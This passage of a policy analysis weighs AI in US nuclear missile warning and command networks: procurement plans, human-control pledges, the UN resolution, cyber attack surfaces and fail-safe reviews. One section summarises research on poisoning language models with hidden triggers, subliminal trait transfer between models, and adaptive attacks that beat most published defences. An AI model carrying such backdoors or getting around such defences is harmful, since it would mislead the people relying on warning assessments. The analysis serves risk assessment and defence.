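
Several projects aim to automate parts of missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Another idea is to compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths in cluttered surroundings.

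The most detailed public description of what the Pentagon wants dates from September 2026, when its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, invited companies to submit proposals. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project as an attempt to cut through the confusion of missile defence. The invitation itself, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), sets these requirements:

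- The software must combine radar and satellite data with live video and classified intelligence reports.
- New data must be available to operators within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two.
- Each result must come with a confidence score, its reasoning and a record of where the data came from.
- The software must still tell closely spaced objects apart when the data are poor.

Companies had until 24 September to reply, so the Pentagon is still looking for this tool. DIU says it is for space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear command. But the same satellites also serve nuclear command, so a tool that merges their data could easily end up informing nuclear commanders too.

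Such a tool would help most against spoofing. If an intruder inserted a false launch into the satellite feed, the software could flag within seconds that no other source supports it, and an analyst could use the record of origins to trace it to that feed. In Hays's scenario, the tool might show whether the heat and the radar echoes come from the same place or are unrelated oddities that coincided. This works only if the attacker has not also gained access to the merging software.

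Software cannot make radars detect a land-based missile before it comes into view, so automation can save time only in the minutes people spend comparing, discussing and passing on what the sensors have already recorded. Nobody has published a figure for how many of those minutes it could save. The DIU requirement of two to five seconds covers only data handling, which was probably never the slowest step.

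DIU also wants the software to produce alerts for use with an analyst in the loop, with a person supervising and able to step in ("on the loop"), or with no person at all, and to send data directly to automated command systems. The same product could therefore support or undermine the middle position, depending on how the buyer sets it up.

### Keeping warning usable when some sensors fail

Software can't recover data that no sensor has collected, so the main answer to blinding is more sensors. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to detect and track missiles. The US Congress's audit office reported in January that nearly $11 billion had already been committed (GAO, 2026). One reason for the constellation is that current satellites have trouble detecting Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons.

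The satellite constellation is the best-funded part of the programme, and it would help against blinding whatever its original purpose. Disabling three satellites would open a serious gap in a constellation of only a handful but would hardly matter in one of 400. Hundreds of satellites also produce more data than a duty team can read, so some of the processing has to be automated. The constellation gives less protection against an attack on the ground stations or on software that all the satellites share.

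AI could also warn operators that a sensor has gone wrong. Agahi describes systems that look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings, which may indicate a fault. He notes that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. The United States is not known to use such a system for nuclear warning. The same system would also detect some cyberattacks, because a hacked sensor may behave as oddly as a broken one. An officer can ignore the sensor in either case, but would still want to know whether it was broken or hacked, because a hack may be the start of a war rather than a maintenance problem.

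Hays wants resilience to come before speed. He asks for "graceful degradation", meaning the system should get gradually worse as parts fail and never collapse all at once. For a warning centre, this could mean a display that shows what the remaining sensors can detect and how far to trust them, so that operators don't mistake a gap in the data for an empty sky.

Admiral Richard Correll, the present head of Strategic Command, argues in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions and treat the information environment as a battlespace in its own right. He also wants autonomous systems to work together with human control.

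### Presenting options sooner

The last task is closest to the president. Hays imagines software that models how a crisis might escalate, simulates an enemy's reaction to each American move and points out options that advisers have missed. It could also help adapt strike plans to the situation, so that a president does not have to rely on plans written for a different crisis.

Official statements favour AI here, but in general terms. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, told the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for more data scientists and saw opportunities to bring AI into the architecture of nuclear systems. A year later, Correll described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission because they allow it to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Arms Control Association's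 *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes Correll's statement as a cause for concern.

The commander probably used "integral" to refer to staff work such as intelligence analysis; otherwise, the word is hard to reconcile with Scharre and Depp's "back seat". Hays wrote in January 2026 that Strategic Command was exploring how AI could speed up human decisions, and that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put it into the critical decision points of the command network. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, went further and found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its command network. That finding looks too strong given Cotton's testimony six months earlier, and the cybersecurity work that Scharre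 and Depp mention makes it out of date.

Faster advice is the weakest part of the case as an answer to cyberattack because it only saves time. It doesn't restore a blinded sensor or a broken link, and if an intruder has planted false data, the software will produce well-organized options based on that data.

AI advice is more valuable after a strike than before one. Hays suggests that AI could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate quickly which forces and communication links have survived. A president who expects to have that information and a way to send orders has less reason to launch within the first 30 minutes. Software that helps repair a broken network is also the best reply to advocates of a dead hand, because it addresses their main worry without handing the launch decision to a machine.

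### What governments have promised

The middle position depends on a rule that people decide whether to launch. Governments and the UN have put versions of this rule in writing several times. Some cover only the launch decision, while others also cover the information on which a leader bases it.

| Text | What it covers | Does it bind? | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | No; a later administration can change it | Yes, through "informing" |
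| Working paper by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No | Yes, though it does not mention AI |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out a president's decision | It is law, but as a statement of policy with the word "should" | Not expressly |
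| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight, in a text about AI in nuclear command, control and communications | No | Yes, if those systems include early warning |

The American promise of 2022 remained in place after the administration changed, at least in the military's statements. Cotton repeated it in testimony in March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, and his wording still covered actions that inform the president as well as those that carry out an order.

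The promise to keep a human in the loop does not specify what that person has to do when the action is "informing". If analysts only have to verify what software has calculated, as they do now, the promise allows almost any automation of warning. If a person has to be able to reach the same conclusion without the software, the present system may already fail to meet it. The promise also does not specify how much time the person must have to check.

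Congress chose narrower language. Under Section 1638, AI should not compromise the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle requiring "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. The second protection is useful against a forged launch order. Section 1638 is the only text in the table with the force of law, but none of its three protections clearly covers a warning centre, and warning is the stage where spoofing is most dangerous. Software that misled the president about an incoming attack would therefore not obviously violate the policy.

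The agreement between Biden and Xi is narrower still. Scharre and Depp, who had called for such a commitment from China in their 2024 article, consider it a valuable first step but say much work remains. An earlier State Department declaration on military AI was a disappointment, according to Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general. The draft included the sentence about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

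### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the resolution on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The nine votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States.

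Six of those nine countries have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not oppose the resolution. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the vote as a sign of the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states over what AI should do in these systems, and the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit.

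The divide can't be the whole explanation, because Britain, France and the United States had promised human control in writing three years earlier and now voted against a demand for it. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it demands human control "pending" that elimination. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence tend to resist language about elimination wherever it appears. They may also dislike having the Assembly make demands about systems they keep secret. These explanations are inferred from the wording, but they fit the three countries' record better than a new willingness to let machines decide.

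The resolution is broader than the agreement between Biden and Xi because it concerns more than the moment of launch. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, describe it as addressing the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control systems. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and most of the states with such systems either voted against this one or could carry on regardless of it.

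### Whether the human decision would still mean anything

All these promises could be kept while the launch decision they protect becomes a formality. Shanahan makes this objection most forcefully. He thinks a ban on automated launch is relatively easy to write because everyone understands the danger. He worries more about software that shapes what leaders believe before they decide, and about the false confidence it may give them.

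Much of that software would sit outside the nuclear network. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many more intelligence and conventional systems feed into them or could. An analyst who isn't thinking about nuclear war might use a language model to summarize reports on Russian troop movements. That summary could go into a broader assessment, and then into a briefing that doesn't mention the model. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know AI has influenced their picture of events, and may not have time to ask in a real crisis.

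In Hays's scenario, the danger could arise when one program sorts several hundred reports and puts five at the top, and another rates the Arctic radar echoes as probably hostile, partly because someone has corrupted its training data. An officer sees that the two assessments agree and, not knowing that both programs used the same intelligence feed, tells the president that confidence is high. A person has approved every step, as the 2022 promise requires, but no one has checked the evidence independently.

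If software finishes an assessment in three minutes when people used to need eight, leaders can use the other five to question it, as supporters of automation hope, or they can come to expect a decision five minutes earlier. Kimball of the Arms Control Association fears the second outcome. He also argues that the speed of AI may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. A president who picks one of three options in a few minutes depends heavily on the people or software that drew them up months before.

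Hays supports a larger role for AI but accepts much of this. He writes that nominal oversight often collapses under time pressure, complexity and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. As an example of the danger of haste, he cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Agahi uses a recent case from conventional war to warn against acting on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. In 2026 the United States used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets in Iran, which greatly shortened the process. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

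Supporters can reply that leaders have relied on machine-sorted evidence since the 1950s. No president has ever looked at raw radar returns, and a tired analyst can mislead a president as badly as a program can. That is true, but an analyst's mistake usually stays in one place, while software may repeat the same mistake in every centre that uses it.

The objection also applies to some tasks more than others. Rerouting a message does not change its content, so it takes no judgement away from the president. Removing an intruder also leaves the evidence unchanged, unless the software shuts out a working sensor by mistake. Ranking reports and drafting options, however, determine what a leader gets to consider. The middle position is therefore strongest on defending and repairing the network, and weakens as the software has more influence over what the president sees.

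### Making human control testable

By late 2026, part of the debate had moved from whether humans should make the launch decision to how to verify that they do. The Arms Control Association's article *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues for agreements between states that turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards. Without such agreements, it argues, human authority over a launch will not be meaningful once AI is widespread.

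Hays offers several measures that a single government could adopt by itself:

- **Outside audits.** Independent testers would try to deceive the system and push it to failure, and would go on checking it after it enters service.
- **Reasons with every result.** Commanders should be able to follow how the software reached an assessment. Hays admits that this gets harder as AI becomes more capable.
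- **Screens that invite thought.** Software would show what each course of action might gain and cost, including diplomatic ones, in place of a choice between yes and no.
- **A record of corrections.** Cleared users could flag or revise the output, and the system would keep every version, somewhat as Wikipedia does.

Shanahan's main proposal is to require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants the military to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, and to share the results with senior leaders before a crisis. Disclosure is, in principle, easy to implement and check, but it does little if the president learns that a model was used and has no time to act on the information.

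Some of these ideas are already procurement requirements. DIU requires companies to supply documentation so that the government can evaluate their algorithms and training data, and the confidence scores and records of origin serve the same purpose. Meeting these requirements doesn't establish that an officer using the tool will question what it shows.

An exercise could measure more directly whether human approval protects against false warnings. Organizers could feed a false attack into the warning software without telling the duty team, and record how often the team rejects it and how long that takes. They could then repeat the exercise with half the time. If the team almost never overrules the software, or stops doing so when the deadline is shorter, its approval adds little protection. A government could set a minimum rejection rate for false attacks and refuse to field software that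 causes officers to fall below that rate. The exercise would also have to include simulated attacks that the team should confirm, since officers who reject everything would pass the first test but miss a genuine launch.

Agreements between rivals are harder to test. Hays proposes talks with China and Russia on banning fully automated launch and formally requiring a human in the loop, but Washington could not watch a Chinese duty team at work, and neither side would show the other its software. Shanahan calls domestic exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole command network in a real crisis.

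## The case that automation gives an attacker more to attack

A duty team could pass every test of its judgement while relying on software that an intruder altered months earlier. Two studies start from this possibility. Unal and Lewis (2018) wrote *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They looked for places where an attacker could interfere with nuclear forces. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) wrote *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organization that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. They worked out what such interference could lead to and what leaders should do about it.

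Both studies argue mainly that the more a network relies on digital parts, the more ways an attacker has into it. The case against automation also depends on showing that letting software judge or act adds danger beyond that of using computers at all.

### Thirteen places to interfere

Unal and Lewis list 13 areas of a nuclear weapons system that an attacker might exploit. The table sorts them into five groups.

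| Group | Areas |
|---|---|
| Links | Between command centres; between allied command centres; from command stations to missiles and their launchers; from missiles back to receivers on the ground and in space |
| Data for aiming and navigation | Targeting information loaded before launch; live targeting data from satellites; live targeting data from ground stations; weather data; the positions of submarines and other launch platforms |
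| Intelligence | Centres that gather and interpret intelligence |
| Production and transport | Digital technology in laboratories and assembly plants; digital technology in transport |
| Autonomous machines | Robotic autonomous systems within the strategic infrastructure |

The list leaves out warning satellites and radars, which Unal and Lewis discuss separately. They warn that tampering with a few key parts of the American warning system would, at the very least, make officers lose confidence in independent confirmation. They don't rank the 13 areas, because they think a successful attack on any of them could compromise the whole system. The list is therefore useful for knowing where to look, but it doesn't show which attacks are likely or how bad each would be.

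Only the last row is about automation itself, but automation is relevant to the other rows too. For example, a program may use an odd position reading that a navigator might have checked against another instrument.

Unal and Lewis extend the idea of automation bias to machines, warning that a program may accept another program's output as uncritically as a person would. They want sceptical people to monitor automated information, and they want algorithms that can examine incoming data critically. They also warn about handing decisions to systems that learn from experience instead of following programmed responses. They expect this to change the safety and resilience of the whole weapons system, and they cite past near misses to argue that human judgement has to stay.

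They also explain how an undiscovered intrusion could make a crisis worse. Malicious code might do nothing until a launch order arrives, and its victim might not find it for years. If one state has secretly disabled another's missiles, the attacker no longer fears them, but the victim still relies on them for protection. Both may then take risks they would avoid if they had the same information.

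### Four scenarios and a premise

NTI put together a study group of former officials, military officers and technical experts, who examined four scenarios:

1. In a crisis with Russia, screens at NORAD show many incoming missiles. The president knows that someone may have faked them, but has no time to find out.
2. Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of American missiles and try to reach their American counterparts. They know that hackers have been trying to get into their systems, and the lines they need are down.
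3. Someone slips malicious code into the parts of a nuclear weapon during manufacture. If the code comes to light in a crisis, leaders have to wonder what else is hidden. A false but believable claim to have planted such code could have the same effect.
4. During unrest in a European country, the security systems fail at a base that stores American nuclear weapons. Weeks later, a weapon turns out to be missing.

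Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call all four scenarios plausible but give no probabilities. Their precedents for the first two are mostly accidents, such as the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 and a 2010 malfunction that cut contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. These accidents show that such failures can happen, but not that an outsider could cause one on purpose at a chosen moment.

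They also think a third party or a non-state group would be the most plausible culprit in the first scenario. A state is more likely to hide a real attack than to fake one, presumably because it would be the target of any retaliation. This limits the danger somewhat, since the actors with the most reason to fake an attack on the United States are probably less capable than a major power.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer start from the premise that attackers may already have compromised any system with digital parts, including nuclear ones. They argue that upgrades keep bringing in new digital components, that much of the manufacturing happens outside secure plants, that nuclear systems depend on the civilian electricity grid, and that an insider could introduce malicious code by accident or on purpose. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had reached a similarly bleak view in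 2013. But as of 2018 nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, and the Pentagon's policy review that year called the command network "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that that description could be true only at a single point in time.

No evidence could refute the premise that a large network contains an intruder, because nobody can prove that such a network is free of them. The premise is therefore a weak factual claim, but it still makes sense as a design rule, because a network designed to work with an intruder inside will also work without one.

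From this premise they reach the opposite conclusion from the dead-hand advocates. No plausible improvement in security would let leaders ignore the chance that a warning is false, so leaders need time to resolve the doubt. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think that more decision time "may be the only way to compensate".

### From digital parts to AI

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer discuss automation only briefly in their 2018 NTI report. They expect cyber risks to grow as systems become more networked and automated, and they ask planners to weigh the benefits of each change against the new weaknesses it brings.

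Three years later, NTI published a study of AI, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Hruby and Miller (2021) call it ironic that AI may be necessary to defend a modern command network when any AI system also gives attackers a new way in. They describe two kinds of attack on machine learning, the type of AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which the system learns. In the other kind, the attacker gives a trained system an input designed to make it go wrong, such as an image with changes too small for a person to see. They add that such attacks are hard to detect and fix because people often can't follow how the system reached its result.

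Hruby and Miller still see a place for AI in nuclear systems. They rate its use for securing communications and advising leaders as fairly low in risk and probably stabilizing. They expect AI to be stabilizing in today's early warning systems too, if governments manage the risks, but are less sure about its use with large new sensor networks. They rate automated retaliation as the riskiest use and want states to avoid it. They would also let the armed forces learn from AI in less dangerous systems before putting it into the nuclear network. So NTI's own technical study supports much of the middle position.

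In 2018 the concern was mainly that someone might break into a system its owners understood. By September 2026, Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, feared that the owners might no longer understand the system well enough to know where it is weak. She argues in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Commercial firms drive its development, largely outside government control. The people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

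### What automation adds to the attack surface

A memo from the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* series of policy proposals argues that AI widens the command network's attack surface through its training data, its code and the inputs it receives in use. The memo reports no tests, but researchers have tested each of these routes on commercial AI. Their results are a reasonable place to start if each is judged by whether it would hold in a closed military network.

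Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of different sizes on text that included a small number of corrupted documents. About 250 of these were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed share of the data, which would make large models safer. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a certain phrase, was harmless.

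A military warning system would not learn from the open internet, so an outsider couldn't poison it just by publishing documents. But real examples of missile launches are scarce, and Hruby and Miller expect developers to fill the gap with simulated ones. An attacker who altered the simulator could corrupt a large part of the training data. The finding about poisoned documents applies more directly to a language model that a contractor buys and adapts to summarize intelligence, because its maker probably trained it on public text.

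An intruder can also tamper with a finished model or with another model that helped to train it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model picked up the preference, although nothing in the numbers appeared to refer to it. Inspecting training data may therefore fail to reveal what a model will learn from it. The effect disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. In a nuclear network, the risk would be greatest if contractors built several tools from one commercial model, which would save money.

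Defenders can filter the live inputs that reach a model, but filters have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

They could try repeatedly and see the result each time. An enemy attacking a closed network would have few attempts and might never see the results, so the real success rate should be much lower, unless the enemy has stolen a copy to practise on. But no warning network is completely closed, because its sensors have to observe the outside world. An enemy who never gets into the network can still put something in front of a satellite or a radar. People can misread such a signal too, but software will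 probably misread it the same way every time, which makes it easier for an enemy to plan an attack that relies on the error.

Each AI tool brings software libraries, specialized chips, data contractors and engineers. Unal and Lewis were already worried about suppliers in 2018. Private companies do much of the nuclear work in the United States and Britain, and most countries buy computer chips on the world market. They also report that investigators found parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea in the wreckage of a North Korean rocket. If a sanctioned state can't control its suppliers, an open economy can't fully control its own.

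In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that a self-copying program had compromised more than 500 packages in npm, a public library of ready-made code used by programmers around the world. A nuclear network should not fetch code from a public library, and its managers can examine each update before installing it. That gives them time to catch a bad update but also delays the good ones. AI makes this dilemma worse because a warning model needs retraining whenever an enemy fields a new missile. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to interfere, but without it the model may not recognize the new missile.

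Isolation from the internet gives limited protection. Unal and Lewis note that Stuxnet reached isolated Iranian centrifuges on a thumb drive, and that submarines, which are hard to reach under water, are easier to reach when they come into port for maintenance.

Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that no single hack or illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's armed forces, because officers and soldiers may use their own judgement in a few narrow circumstances. If autonomous systems replace them, one successful intrusion at the top could give an attacker control of much of the force. His argument is about how organizations work and includes no measurements, but it fits the nuclear case well. Unal and Lewis describe a US Navy procedure under which a submarine that receives a launch order at an unexpected time must surface and validate it. The procedure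 depends on someone aboard finding the order surprising. A program could follow the same rule only if its designers had defined in advance what counts as unexpected.

Human oversight can also fail. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with operators in the loop. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer count people among the major weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, so removing an officer removes a possible traitor as well as someone who might doubt false data. Keeping the possible doubter is probably more important in a warning centre, where the main danger is that everyone believes the same false data. In equipment maintenance, where one person with a thumb drive can do great harm, removing the possible traitor may matter more.

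There is good evidence that AI tools have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Whether more automation makes a network easier to attack overall depends on what the automation replaces and what it can do. A model that only flags suspicious network traffic gives an attacker a new target but little power. If the same model could disconnect a radar, an attacker who corrupted it could blind the warning centre. Both 2018 reports, written before most of these tools existed, come close to only counting entry points, which misses this difference.

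### More decision time

Advocates of automation also want more decision time, but through faster processing. Messmer, writing for Chatham House seven years after Unal and Lewis, agrees that AI in early warning could give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. She also warns that a false alarm could be devastating if nobody can explain how the software produced it. Software could save minutes at most, while a change of policy could give a president hours without adding components to the network.

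One option is to stop treating the arrival of the enemy's missiles as the deadline for deciding whether to retaliate. Waiting works very well against spoofing, because a faked attack from Russia would be exposed within about half an hour, when no missiles landed. No improvement in software can identify a fake as clearly. Waiting also helps against blinding, since it gives technicians time to restore a sensor or find another.

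Waiting helps much less when a cyberattack cuts communication links. If a nuclear attack is also under way, a president who waits may be unable to get an order through, or may be dead. NTI's study group discussed a solution, the "decide under attack" option that a Carnegie paper later proposed. On hearing of an incoming attack, the president would order a response to take effect after, say, ten hours, perhaps only if explosions had confirmed the attack. Hruby and Miller credit the idea to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral in the group.

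The group could not agree on the delayed launch order. Supporters thought it would strengthen deterrence and still let the president cancel if the warning proved false. Others feared that a president would give a delayed order too easily, that cancelling it might fail for technical reasons, or that news of it might leak and provoke the attack it was meant to answer. Some disliked that the order would go ahead without another human decision if the president died during the ten-hour delay. The option would then be a limited form of automated response, though one that a president had initiated. A cyberattack that prevented cancellation would turn a false alarm into a nuclear strike, so the link used to cancel the order would need at least as much protection as the link used to launch.

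Unal and Lewis would also involve more people in the decision. Consulting more advisers would use up some of the time gained, but a ten-hour window, unlike a six-minute one, leaves plenty of time for it.

### Systems that do not share a flaw

If any part of the network may already be corrupt, it helps to have other parts that the same attack would not reach. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend a variety of components and suppliers, more use of non-digital equipment and less complexity. Unal and Lewis point out that nuclear command already uses both digital and analogue routes.

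Making a warning system more varied also makes it less simple. Two different warning programs have more code than one and need two groups of experts to maintain them, so an attacker has more places to get in. But getting into one program no longer gives control of both. Torges calls this containment, which means limiting how much of the force a single compromised point can reach. This tradeoff is good for a command network, because a break-in that confuses one of the two systems produces a visible disagreement between them, which is a reason to wait.

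Buying AI warning models from different companies does not guarantee that the models will have different faults. Two companies could train their models on the same simulated launches, and an error in the simulation would then appear in both. *Subliminal Learning* suggests that building both models from the same commercial base model could cause a similar problem. A buyer would have to ask where the data and the base model came from, as well as who sold the product. An analogue line or a separately built radar avoids this problem, although someone must still be able to repair it in thirty years.

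### Promises not to attack command networks

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also want states to agree not to use cyber weapons against one another's nuclear systems. They acknowledge that conventional forces share so much of the nuclear network that a promise to spare it would also put much of an enemy's ordinary military communications off limits. Such a promise would be hard to agree on and "essentially impossible to verify". States could instead separate their conventional and nuclear systems and apply the promise only to the nuclear ones, but that would take years of work.

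Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer see one benefit even in a promise that nobody can check. If the major powers had renounced such attacks, a government that found an intruder could more readily assume that a non-state group was responsible, and would be less likely to retaliate against a rival. The argument is clever, but a state that broke the promise would also be presumed innocent, and in a crisis few leaders would give a rival the benefit of the doubt.

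Governments also have reasons to preserve their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Unal and Lewis cite reports that the United States got into parts of North Korea's missile programme and caused tests to fail. They add that a state which discovers a software flaw may prefer to save it for its own attacks rather than tell the manufacturer.

American and Russian experts outside government, whom NTI brought together in 2020 and 2021, made more practical proposals. They asked both countries to refrain from cyber interference with nuclear systems, including warning systems, and to drop policies that threaten a nuclear response to a cyberattack. They also proposed that any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear forces should need approval at the same level as the use of nuclear weapons, which in the United States means the president.

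The approval rule is the most useful of these because a government can adopt it alone. It would keep a junior commander from causing a nuclear crisis by hacking a satellite that carries warning data, but a president could still choose to take the risk. The rule also works only if the hackers know what the satellite does.

Prospects for anything more formal are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and a review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus the same year, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless thinks that agreement may be easier on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear topics, and has started a project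 to find measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept. Agreement may not extend to hacking, because a government gives up little by making a promise about who decides on a launch, while a promise about hacking would take away a weapon that some governments probably want.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of a state's nuclear systems that looks for paths to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Each country can review its own systems without negotiating with others. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* outlines the American review. NTI worked with Congress to include it in the defence act for 2022, which required the Pentagon to have independent experts examine how safe, secure and reliable the country's nuclear systems are. The experts finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing. NTI has since held workshops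 with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan to interest them in reviews of their own.

NTI's account offers a download of the final report of a Pentagon advisory committee on nuclear fail-safe and risk reduction, but it doesn't summarize any of the findings. A public report can include little about specific weaknesses, because a list of them would help an attacker.

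Williams wants a new generation of reviews that deal with AI. She argues that some assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can show whether a technology is sound. A review that ended in 2024 is also little help in assessing software that arrived in 2026. A review every few years would be too slow for systems that change with every retraining, so reviewers would also have to check each important update.

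Reviewers need a standard to judge by. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, modeled on the numerical safety limits that regulators set for civil nuclear power. Reviewers would then at least have to compare a system with AI to the same system without it. The method works for parts that wear out at a known rate, but it suits cyberattack badly because an attacker looks for the weakest point and can change tactics once defenders have fixed it. Unal and Lewis think these probabilities are so hard to calculate that reviewers should describe threats, weaknesses and consequences in words.

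The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a more workable standard, in which testers attack the software and its operators together, in conditions as close as possible to real use, while the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. The tests would produce a record of which attacks succeeded, and reviewers could use it without claiming to know the probability of a nuclear war.

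### Two objections

Defenders of modernization object that the old equipment must be replaced anyway, because spare parts run out and the people who understand the machines retire. Old equipment isn't necessarily safe either. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer note that many digital nuclear systems are already old by technological standards. The Federation of American Scientists' memo puts the cost of renewing the American nuclear forces at $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years, and that programme is expected to continue.

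The objection is right about digitization, and it weakens the 2018 reports to the extent that they argue from digital parts alone, but it doesn't settle whether to automate. A new radio link can carry messages without evaluating them, and a new display can show radar tracks without ranking them. The Pentagon can replace the hardware now and decide on each automated function separately, once tests of that function exist. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests a sensible order, with opportunities for AI in planning and predicting maintenance needs, but human judgement first in critical decisions.

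The other objection is that the country may lose its silo-based missiles unless it launches them before the attack lands. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that launching on warning may leave less than 20 minutes to decide, so advice to wait ten hours is no help for these missiles.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledge this pressure but leave it largely unresolved. They ask the military for options that add time and still allow an effective response. The United States has a fairly good option, since it could accept the loss of its silo missiles and reply with its submarines. It would lose weapons it can do without, but it would be nearly certain that the attack was real before it replied. An enemy that knew of this plan would gain little, because the submarines alone could destroy that enemy.

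The case for waiting is weaker for a country that keeps most of its weapons in silos or has few submarines at sea. It would first have to build forces that can survive an attack, which is expensive and takes many years. Even the United States could wait only if its orders could still reach its submarines after an attack. That requires a command network that keeps working under attack, which may include software that finds a surviving route for messages. Those who want to slow the launch decision therefore have a reason to accept some automation in the communication links, provided it can carry orders but not create them.

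## How vulnerable the networks are

How much software the communication links need depends on how easily an attacker could break them, which nobody outside government can judge with much confidence. The public evidence consists of audits, advisory studies, a few accidents and some intrusions. Most of it concerns ordinary weapons or office computers, so it is only indirect evidence about the command network.

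The arguments for and against automation assume different amounts of vulnerability. Critics of automation fear that an intruder could corrupt one program or sensor feed, which would take only one successful break-in. The case for an automated response depends on an attacker being able to disable every communication route to the forces and keep them all disabled. Evidence that intruders can get into the networks doesn't show that they could do this.

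### Tests on weapons in general

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed the Pentagon's own test reports on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing had flaws that an enemy could use to endanger the weapon's mission.

Two testers got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One group of testers made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue, and a team that had taken over the operators' terminals could watch their screens in real time.

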